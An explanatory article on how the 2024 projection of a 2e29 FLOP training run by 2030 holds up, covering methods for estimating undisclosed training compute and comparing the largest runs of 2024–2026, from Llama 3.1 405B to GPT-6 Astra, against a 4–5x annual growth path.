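# How projections of the largest AI training run in 2030 have been revised since 2024

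## The 2024 projection and what it assumed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters track it because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because it has grown unusually steadily. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024 by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. Epoch AI expected electric power to limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

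### Terms and units

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Large training runs are usually compared with GPT-4's, which used roughly 2e25 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the figure, and Epoch AI estimated it from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models, labels the figure "speculative", which means it may be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

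Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak speeds from the specification sheet. In a real run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and the share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, and forecasters often assume 40%.

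Speed also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on 8-bit ones. Epoch AI measured stocks of H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision in 2024 and now measures them at 8-bit. The switch seldom changes how one chip compares with another, because most chips run twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. But a calculation that mixes 16-bit and 8-bit speeds will be off by a factor of two.

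A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the utilisation and the training time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, that is 16,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6.2 million seconds, or about 4e25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 3.8e25.

All of that went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of it. The 2030 projection therefore starts from a pretraining run. Developers then use post-training to get the model to follow instructions and to improve particular skills such as coding. In reinforcement learning (RL), one kind of post-training, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. The Llama Team used simpler methods, on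 the grounds that more complex RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

### From one Llama run to 6 gigawatts

The figure of 2e29 FLOP matches an extrapolation of past growth in training compute. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (May 2024), Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable models, about 4.2x a year after 2018 for models among the ten largest at release, and about 5x a year after 2020 for the largest language models. As a check, it projected forward from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020 at 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year gave 1e25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date and growth of 5x gave 3e25, compared with an estimated 2e25 for GPT-4 itself. Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as the baseline for future growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks.

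The 2030 projection used the lower part of that range. Multiplying Llama's 3.8e25 FLOP by 4.1 for each of six years gives about 2e29 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times the original run.

To turn this into electricity, Epoch AI began with Llama's cluster. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Servers and networking nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, so each chip needs about 1,700 watts of site capacity and 16,000 chips need 27 megawatts (MW). A run 5,000 times larger would not need 5,000 times the power. Chips had been gaining 1.28x a year in computation per watt, which compounds to about 4x over six years. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double the work per watt again. Runs had also been lengthening by 20% a year, enough to make them 3x longer by 2030 and so spread the same work over more days. Together these savings come to a factor of 24:

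27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded the result to 6 GW for the whole site, including cooling and other overhead. The computing equipment alone would draw closer to 5 GW, and some industry figures count only this IT power. For comparison, all data centres in the United States together drew an average of a little over 20 GW in 2024.

Epoch AI then estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow in 2030. The ranges are 80% intervals. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Latency is the unavoidable delay in passing results between chips, and it limits how many training steps fit into a given number of months.

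| Constraint | Supply or limit in 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1–5 GW at one campus, 2–45 GW across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

On a logarithmic scale, the headline figure is in the middle of the range that power supply was estimated to allow, which leaves little margin. Chips looked less limiting, with a central estimate of 9e29 FLOP. Epoch AI nevertheless thought power supply would be easier to expand than chip production, because many firms can build power plants with three to five years' notice, while chip production depends on a handful of companies with highly specialised labour. Data had the widest range, partly because nobody knows how much images and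 video can substitute for text.

A 5 GW campus could not quite power a run needing 6 GW. Epoch AI estimated that such a campus could still reach 2e29 FLOP if the run lasted more than 300 days, compared with about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days. It also assumed that a company could train one model across several sites, which raised its central estimate of the power available to the best-resourced developer to about 8 GW.

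### The feasible run, the largest cluster and the actual run

The projection concerned what would be physically possible, so a developer that stopped at 1e28 FLOP in 2030 because investors would not fund a larger run would not refute it. Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, or about half as much if the run took twice as long. It considered such spending plausible but did not attempt a thorough analysis of investment decisions.

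The feasible run is the largest that one company could carry out given limits on power, chips, data and latency, after its competitors take their share of the supply. It is much smaller than a run using all the world's AI chips would be. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024) that the world's entire output of AI chips might support a run of up to 1e30 FLOP by the end of the decade. He thought it quite unlikely that anyone could use the whole stock that way, because companies compete for chips and need many of them for inference (running finished models for users).

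The largest cluster is the biggest group of chips that one company has installed and can use together, though the company may divide it among many jobs. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. The site would deliver about 1.4e27 FLOP if it trained a single model for that long. The largest run that Epoch AI had identified by September 2026, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP.

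The size of the actual run is the compute a developer spends on the final training of one released model, excluding experiments and failed attempts. It can grow faster than the company's stock of chips for a while. Epoch AI has studied lead times, the delays between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. It observed that even if these delays slow investment, laboratories could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

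Forecasts often conflate the size of training run a cluster could support with the size of the run that will actually happen. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a follow-up commissioned by Google DeepMind, states that clusters costing more than $100 billion "could support" runs of about 1e29 FLOP. This is an estimate of capacity, and forecasting an actual run also requires an assumption about how the owner will use the cluster.

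### Assumptions that events can test

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large differences by 2030. Starting from Llama's run, six years of growth at 3x a year leads to 2.8e28 FLOP, 4x to 1.6e29 and 5x to 5.9e29. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If new runs fall below that path, the forecast of the largest actual run should come down, but the estimate of the largest feasible run doesn't have to, because it depends on supply limits.

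Epoch AI's 2024 projection allowed for single sites of up to 5 GW, when the most energy-hungry industrial plants, such as aluminium smelters, drew around 1 GW. Under its efficiency assumptions, each gigawatt used for 100 days in 2030 adds about 1.4e28 FLOP. Building larger campuses, or building them sooner, therefore raises the size of the largest feasible run if there are enough chips to fill them, while delays reduce it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. So far, that is within the range of 1.9x to 2.9x implied by the projection, which assumed 30% to 100% more chips each year, with each new chip 44% faster than one from the year before.

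Efficiency could also improve less than projected. The fourfold gain per watt requires chip designers to keep up their earlier pace for six years. The doubling from 8-bit training looks safer, since Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely use the format, but developers can make that switch only once. The projection did not include a further gain from 4-bit training.

The projection's power estimate was much lower because it assumed longer training runs. It assumed runs three times as long as Llama's 72 days, which is 216 days, or about seven months. If runs in 2030 lasted only 100 days, the same 2e29 FLOP would need about 12 GW. Sevilla told Filan that runs might become two or perhaps three times as long as the typical 100 days, but should not get much longer because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started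 early. More recent measurements by Epoch AI show that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, faster than the projection assumed. They also point to a limit, since runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and developers will reach that length around 2027 on the current trend. After that, further growth in training compute has to come from more or faster chips.

The assumption about fleet share, the part of a company's computing capacity that one run uses, has the least support. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company, probably Google, would hold about 33% of all AI chips and use 80% of its share for training, so a single run could use 26% of all AI chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb. If serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and training compute then quadruples, about four-fifths of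 the new total goes to training. But that four-fifths covers all of a company's training, and the projection assigns it to one run. Epoch AI defended this by arguing that a company can use new capacity for a big run first and to serve users later.

The projection assumes that the leading company of 2030 will use four-fifths of its fleet for its largest run. Meta used far less for the projection's own reference case, Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on 16,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had between 150,000 and 600,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, so the run used between 3% and 11% of its fleet. If the leading company of 2030 uses a tenth of its fleet instead of four-fifths, its largest run will be one-eighth the size, even with the same total chips and power.

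Of the projection's assumptions, the one about spending matters most to the size of the actual run. Sevilla told Filan that computation per dollar had improved by only about 35% a year, and that training compute had grown rapidly mainly because developers were willing to spend more. Epoch AI estimated that spending on training runs had been rising about 2.5x a year. Investment also affects what is feasible, so what is feasible and what developers will actually run are less separate than the projection suggests. The projection's supply figures include the expansion plans of chip makers and utilities, which build when they expect customers. A fall in AI spending would therefore shrink the supply as well as the runs. A surge could increase the supply, since Epoch AI conservatively assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were then forecasting.

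## How the compute of an undisclosed training run is estimated

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to calculate its training compute, but most developers of larger models no longer disclose this much. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of their most resource-intensive recent models without giving parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on how much they disclose, rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI lists computing resources among the major gaps in disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Most of the recent points on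 the growth trend are therefore estimates made by outsiders.

### Counting operations

The most accurate method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12, or 3.8e25 FLOP.

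The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the formula's estimate for Llama with a detailed count that included this computation. The detailed count was 4.06e25 FLOP, and the formula's estimate was only about 6% lower.

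The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Using the larger number would overstate its compute 18-fold. If a developer discloses nothing, an analyst has to guess both inputs, and an error in either one changes the estimate by the same proportion.

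### Estimating from hardware

When the size of a model is secret, analysts often know more about the chips and can use the same calculation as in the earlier Llama example:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

In *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the online forum LessWrong, uses the shortcut that an H100 performs about 1e21 FLOP a month at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

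Utilisation is usually the least certain input when a developer has disclosed the chips and the training time. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because that avoids guessing utilisation. The two methods agree fairly well. Across 23 models where both were possible, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4x. They also cite earlier work in which the gap was at most about 2x, even when analysts had to guess some inputs.

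Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, based on known details of Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those hours would yield about 3.5e26 FLOP, but Epoch AI's figure for the model is about 5e26. Reaching the higher figure would require either 57% utilisation or some 8-bit arithmetic. A gap of this size is normal for hardware estimates and too small to change a 2030 forecast much.

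### Estimating from cost or benchmark scores

Sometimes the only evidence is what a run cost. Dividing the cost by the price of an hour on one chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into FLOP. For such calculations, Epoch AI has assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation in pretraining. It draws many random combinations from these ranges to find the uncertainty in the result. Even if the cost were known to be exactly $30 million, the estimate could fall anywhere from about 5e24 to 2.5e25 FLOP, a fivefold range.

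The cost is often vague too. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to estimate that the training took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. A quoted cost may also include salaries, experiments or the purchase of chips that the developer will use again, all of which should be excluded from the calculation.

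Another way to estimate compute is from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of its abilities. Epoch AI collected scores for models with known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then used each curve to find the compute that matched an undisclosed model's score, and took the median. To test the method, it left some models with known compute out of the fit and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP instead of 3.8e25, but for DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6e24 instead of 1.0e24.

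The method is probably less accurate for newer models than in these tests. As training methods improve, later models reach the same score with less compute, so the curve overestimates their compute. For this reason, Epoch AI chose not to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than expected from their training compute. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

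Estimating compute from a model's scores can also give figures that are far too low. In a mid-2025 list, Epoch AI used this method to put GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times its figure for GPT-4. Nesov estimated about 6e26 FLOP for models of that generation, based on the hardware available to leading developers at the time. When the two methods disagree by a factor of ten, hardware is the better guide to the order of magnitude, because a model can have disappointing scores for many reasons besides low compute.

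### Confidence labels

Epoch AI uses three labels for compute estimates in its database, including the "speculative" label on GPT-4's. Each label corresponds to a 90% interval, and the last column below converts that interval into time, assuming compute grows 4.5x a year.

| Label | Error in either direction | Typical evidence | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | Published technical details | 9 months |
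| Likely | 10x | A detailed leak or an engineer's remarks on a podcast | 18 months |
| Speculative | 31x | Comparison with similar models, or guesses about hardware and training time | 27 months |

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, illustrates a Confident estimate with a developer that discloses in a technical paper that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The label describes the least certain of three recorded values: compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a low-confidence label because its parameter count is unknown. The graph in Epoch AI's *AI Models* marks Speculative records with small question marks.

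A single Speculative record is weak evidence of whether growth is on trend, because its error could amount to more than two years of growth. Fitting a trend to many models partly cancels independent errors, but not errors that all the models share. For example, if analysts assume 16-bit precision after most developers have moved to 8-bit, all the recent estimates will be too low.

### Nesov's estimate for early 2026

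In April 2026, Nesov applied the hardware method to the largest models then emerging, which were Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Neither company had disclosed the compute. Nesov began with the computing capacity of each company in late 2025, about 1 to 2 GW, and assumed that one pretraining run would occupy 300 MW of it. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which have similar total speed at 8-bit precision. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the calculation is:

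200,000 × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9e6 s ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

Nesov inferred the use of 8-bit arithmetic partly from the design of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia designed Rubin to run 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, up from twice as fast in earlier generations. That would be an odd choice if its largest customers still trained mainly in 16-bit.

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption varies at a time. The last two rows combine all the low values and all the high values, respectively.

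| Assumption changed | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3e27 |
| 16-bit precision | 6.3e26 |
| 100,000 chips | 6.3e26 |
| 400,000 chips | 2.5e27 |
| Two months | 8.4e26 |
| Six months | 2.5e27 |
| 30% utilisation | 9.5e26 |
| 50% utilisation | 1.6e27 |
| All low values | 1.6e26 |
| All high values | 6.3e27 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, but the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, the combined error is about a factor of three either way. Epoch AI would still label the estimate Speculative under its rules, because the number of chips, the precision and the training time are all guesses.

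A second estimate for Mythos on the same forum came to about 5e26 FLOP, on the assumption that Anthropic used a third of the roughly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in Amazon's Rainier cluster for three months at 30% utilisation. Nesov got a higher figure almost entirely by assuming 1.8 times as many chips and a utilisation 1.3 times as high. The number of chips is harder to settle than the utilisation, because outsiders can count the chips at a site but cannot see how the company divides them among jobs.

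### The dispute over model size

Nesov also checked whether a model could make good use of so much compute. Research on scaling suggests that each compute budget has a best balance between model size and training data. Nesov put this balance at about 120 tokens per active parameter for a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. A run of 1.3e27 FLOP would then suit a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, 10 trillion total parameters and 160 trillion training tokens.

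Another commenter questioned the ratio of eight total parameters per active one, known as the model's sparsity. GPT-4 reportedly had about that ratio, but most open models since then have roughly 20, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has 30. The commenter also pointed to a March 2026 presentation by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, which mentioned a GPT model with 2 trillion total parameters, whose limits on text length matched those of GPT-5. This suggested to the commenter that OpenAI's models were smaller and sparser than Nesov supposed.

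Nesov replied that Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they lack the compute to train models with many active parameters. On this view, a company with more compute would activate more of the model. Nesov thought Huang's slide probably described a model of GPT-4's shape, but the commenter answered that Huang had given a different size for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, two years earlier. Neither side had direct evidence from OpenAI or Anthropic. In a later discussion, a critic of the low ratio became more open to it for the largest models, where training data is scarce.

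Sparsity alone does not change the hardware estimate. Under Nesov's assumptions, a model with 30 total parameters for each active one needs about 240 training tokens per active parameter, and the same 1.3e27 FLOP would suit a model with a little under 1 trillion active parameters and 28 trillion in total. The number of active parameters matters more. The commenter guessed that GPT-5 had about 100 billion. Using 1.3e27 FLOP to train a model that small would take about 2,200 trillion tokens, 11 times the unique data that Nesov thinks is available. Evidence that the largest models of 2026 had so few active parameters would therefore suggest that their developers had used much less of their hardware for pretraining.

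A moderately small model is weaker evidence of a small run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers often train a smaller model on more data than would give the best performance for the training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to users. Meta used more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B without making the model larger.

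### What to count

Even with perfect information, analysts would publish different figures for the same model if some counted only the final training run and others included experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI spent less compute on the final training run of the newer model. Including experiments would probably put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

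The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, so governments also need fixed definitions. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for calculating training compute allow developers a 30% margin of error and count every operation equally, whatever its precision. They leave out exploratory experiments but include RL and other fine-tuning.

Including RL complicates the estimate because a model in RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for RL, about half its range for pretraining. If a developer spent equal chip time on each, RL would account for half the cost of the run but only about a third of the FLOP. The database descriptions also differ on whether the main compute figure includes RL. Our World in Data describes the figure as pretraining plus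 fine-tuning, while Epoch AI says it records fine-tuning in a separate column.

A larger "teacher" model can also help train a smaller "student" model, a technique called distillation. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A student trained with 1e25 FLOP would therefore count as a 1e25 model even if its teacher had used 1e27 FLOP. This is a reasonable way to measure the student's own run, but it understates the compute a competitor would need to build the same model from scratch.

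The two European documents differ on synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model generates. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples that the developer discards, unless the data is public. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for data that other developers could reuse, but would count it for data that depends on the current state of the model in training. The choice can change the total a great deal. Suppose a model generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so generating the answers takes more than three times as much compute as training on the selected ones. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, choosing a move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it.

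When a developer builds on or continues training an old model, Epoch AI and the Commission both include the old model's pretraining in the new model's total. This is the right figure for the compute behind one model, but adding up such totals would count the same pretraining several times. There is more disagreement about combined models. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's approach gives 1e26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 1e25, because merging seldom adds capabilities in proportion to the compute.

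The compute of one final training run is the most suitable figure to compare with the 2024 projection, with reinforcement learning listed separately where possible. The projection of 2e29 FLOP did not include compute used for teacher models, discarded data or earlier generations of a model, so adding these to recent runs would make growth look faster than it was.

### Checking a published figure

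- Find out which method produced the figure. Counts based on published parameters and tokens are usually the most reliable, and benchmark estimates for recent models the least.
- For a hardware estimate, check that the peak speed matches the precision used in training.
- Ask how many chips the run used. The number installed at the site is only an upper limit.
- For a mixture-of-experts model, make sure that the calculation uses active parameters.
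- Look for RL, synthetic data and reused base models in the total, and compare it only with figures that treat them the same way.
- Try a second method. If two estimates differ by more than about 2x, at least one of the inputs is probably wrong.
- Don't rank two models when the gap between them is smaller than the error in either estimate.

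## The largest training runs of 2024–2026 against the 4–5x growth path

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, at about 5e26 FLOP. Several 2026 models probably used two or three times as much compute, but their developers have not confirmed this, so outsiders have to infer the figures from a few facts about the chips. Whether training compute has kept growing 4–5x a year depends partly on these inferences, and even more on which earlier model is used as the baseline.

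### The runs since mid-2024

Nesov infers a figure for each year's largest models from the hardware that leading developers had at the time (*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, 2026). He assigns 1.3e27 FLOP "probably" to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and "possibly" to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). xAI had not released Grok 5 by early December 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

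| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | High-precision | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | High-precision | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 or about 6e26 | Low-precision (lower figure), inferred (higher) | Epoch AI, Nesov |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced) | 5.2e25 | High-precision, but preliminary | Epoch AI |
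| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | Significant uncertainty | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 1.3e27 | Inferred from hardware | Nesov |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | up to about 1.3e27 | Inferred from hardware | Nesov |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 1.6e27 | Calculated below from the chip count | Axios (chip count only) |
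| Grok 5 | Unreleased | Unknown | None | 新智元 |

The labels for models up to Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which grades its estimates from most to least reliable as "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". Eight of the 33 models on the list, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute figure.

Grok 3 matters most to the comparison. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in its dataset above 1e26 FLOP. Grok 3 used 12 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out seven months earlier. Epoch AI gives the estimate its highest confidence label because xAI and its head, Elon Musk, had publicly discussed the hardware and training time.

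Behemoth has the same label because Meta was still training it when the list appeared. Epoch AI calculated its training compute from the model's parameters and training tokens. Even if Meta had completed the run as planned, it would have used about a ninth as much compute as Grok 3's.

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is based on comparisons with other Claude models. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP to train. It thought that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model, and that Opus 4, a larger model, probably took 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. The published figure of 1.5e26 FLOP is near the top of that range.

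### Grok 4's compute, energy and cost

Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's energy use and cost from its estimate of 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for 102 days. That estimate and the 5e26 FLOP figure both rely largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

To get from chip time to electricity, it used about the same 1.7 kW of site power per H100 as in the 2024 projection, and assumed that average draw during training is about three-quarters of that peak:

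246 million hours × 1.7 kW × 0.75 ≈ 314 GWh

Epoch AI reports this as 310 GWh, which is what about 31 wind turbines produce in a year.

It estimated the cost in two ways. The first multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, which gives a median of $490 million. The second uses the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how quickly the chips lose their value, charges the run for the share of their purchase price lost during training, and adds electricity at $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh. This also gives a median of $490 million, of which electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million.

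The agreement suggests that the rental price is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the size of the run because both methods depend on the same estimate of how much hardware xAI used and for how long. If xAI used half as many chip-hours, both the cost and the energy would be about half as large.

Carbon emissions and water use also scale with electricity use. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis ran mainly on gas turbines during the training, and at 0.49 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the run emitted about 154,000 tons. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 750 million litres of water, three-quarters of it at the data centre and the rest in generating the power.

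### The runs of 2026

OpenAI has disclosed more about the hardware for GPT-6 Astra than for most of its recent models. Greg Brockman, its president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that the training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. He gave no figure for the compute and would not discuss the model's size or design.

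The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each GPU has two processor dies, and Nesov puts each die at 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so one GPU is equal to about 2.5 H100s. With the assumptions that Nesov used for Mythos, three months at 40% utilisation, the run comes to:

100,000 × 5e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9e6 s ≈ 1.6e27 FLOP

The result would be 8e26 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.2e27 for a six-month run in 8-bit. Utilisation may also have been below 40%. Brockman said much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, which suggests the run included a good deal of post-training, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

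Some coverage of Astra greatly overstated the hardware used. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) has the right unit in its headline, but its text refers to 100,000 server racks. A Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and draws at least 140 kW, so 100,000 racks would need at least 14 GW. OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,400 racks and draws 200 to 250 MW.

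Brockman's remark also limits how large GPT-5.5 could have been. If Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, GPT-5.5 used no more than that. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Grace Blackwell systems in Abilene, Texas, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. Nesov's 1.3e27 FLOP would take about 80,000 of these GPUs for three months, which is just within that limit. Astra may therefore have been only slightly larger than GPT-5.5.

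Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with other estimates. Nesov also argues that Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4, but four times Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 is 6e26 FLOP, less than half of 1.3e27. Either Opus 4 used at least twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimated, or Mythos 5 used less than Nesov thinks. Anthropic's prices are not enough to determine which is true. Mythos 5 costs twice as much per input token as Opus 4.6, which is compatible with a model up to about twice as large, but Nesov thinks the price includes a wide profit margin.

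Grok 5 might have set a clear record if xAI had kept to its schedule. In November 2025 Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026 he said xAI was training seven models at its Colossus 2 site, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a securities filing from May in which SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said it was still training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. 新智元 reports that on 10 November Musk suggested Grok 5 might need another two or three months.

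The parameter count gives only a rough idea of Grok 5's training compute. Doubling both a model's size and its training data quadruples the compute, so a version of Grok 3 scaled up this way to 6 trillion parameters would take about 1.8e27 FLOP. By the same rule, the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 5e27 FLOP. The actual figures could be much lower if xAI activates a smaller part of the model for each token.

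### How the starting point changes the result

The table below extends growth of 4x and 5x a year from three different models, counting in whole months.

| Starting model | Compute at start (FLOP) | July 2025, 4x to 5x | December 2026, 4x to 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2e25 | 5.1e26 to 8.5e26 | 3.6e27 to 8.4e27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.5e26 to 1.9e26 | 1.1e27 to 1.9e27 |
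| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 8.2e26 to 9.0e26 | 5.8e27 to 8.8e27 |

Grok 4 was almost exactly on the 4x growth path from GPT-4 when it came out, but far ahead of even the 5x path from Llama. The difference between the two starting points is larger for 2026. A run of 1.6e27 FLOP falls between the 4x and 5x paths from Llama, but it is less than half of what 4x growth from GPT-4 would give by December 2026.

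A growth path that starts from Llama is too low and makes ordinary later runs look like fast growth, because Llama was itself below the trend. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would have produced a run of about 1.3e26 FLOP by July 2024, more than three times Llama's. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, had already used more compute than Llama, at 5e25 FLOP. Starting from Grok 3 has the opposite effect, because it was unusually large for its date.

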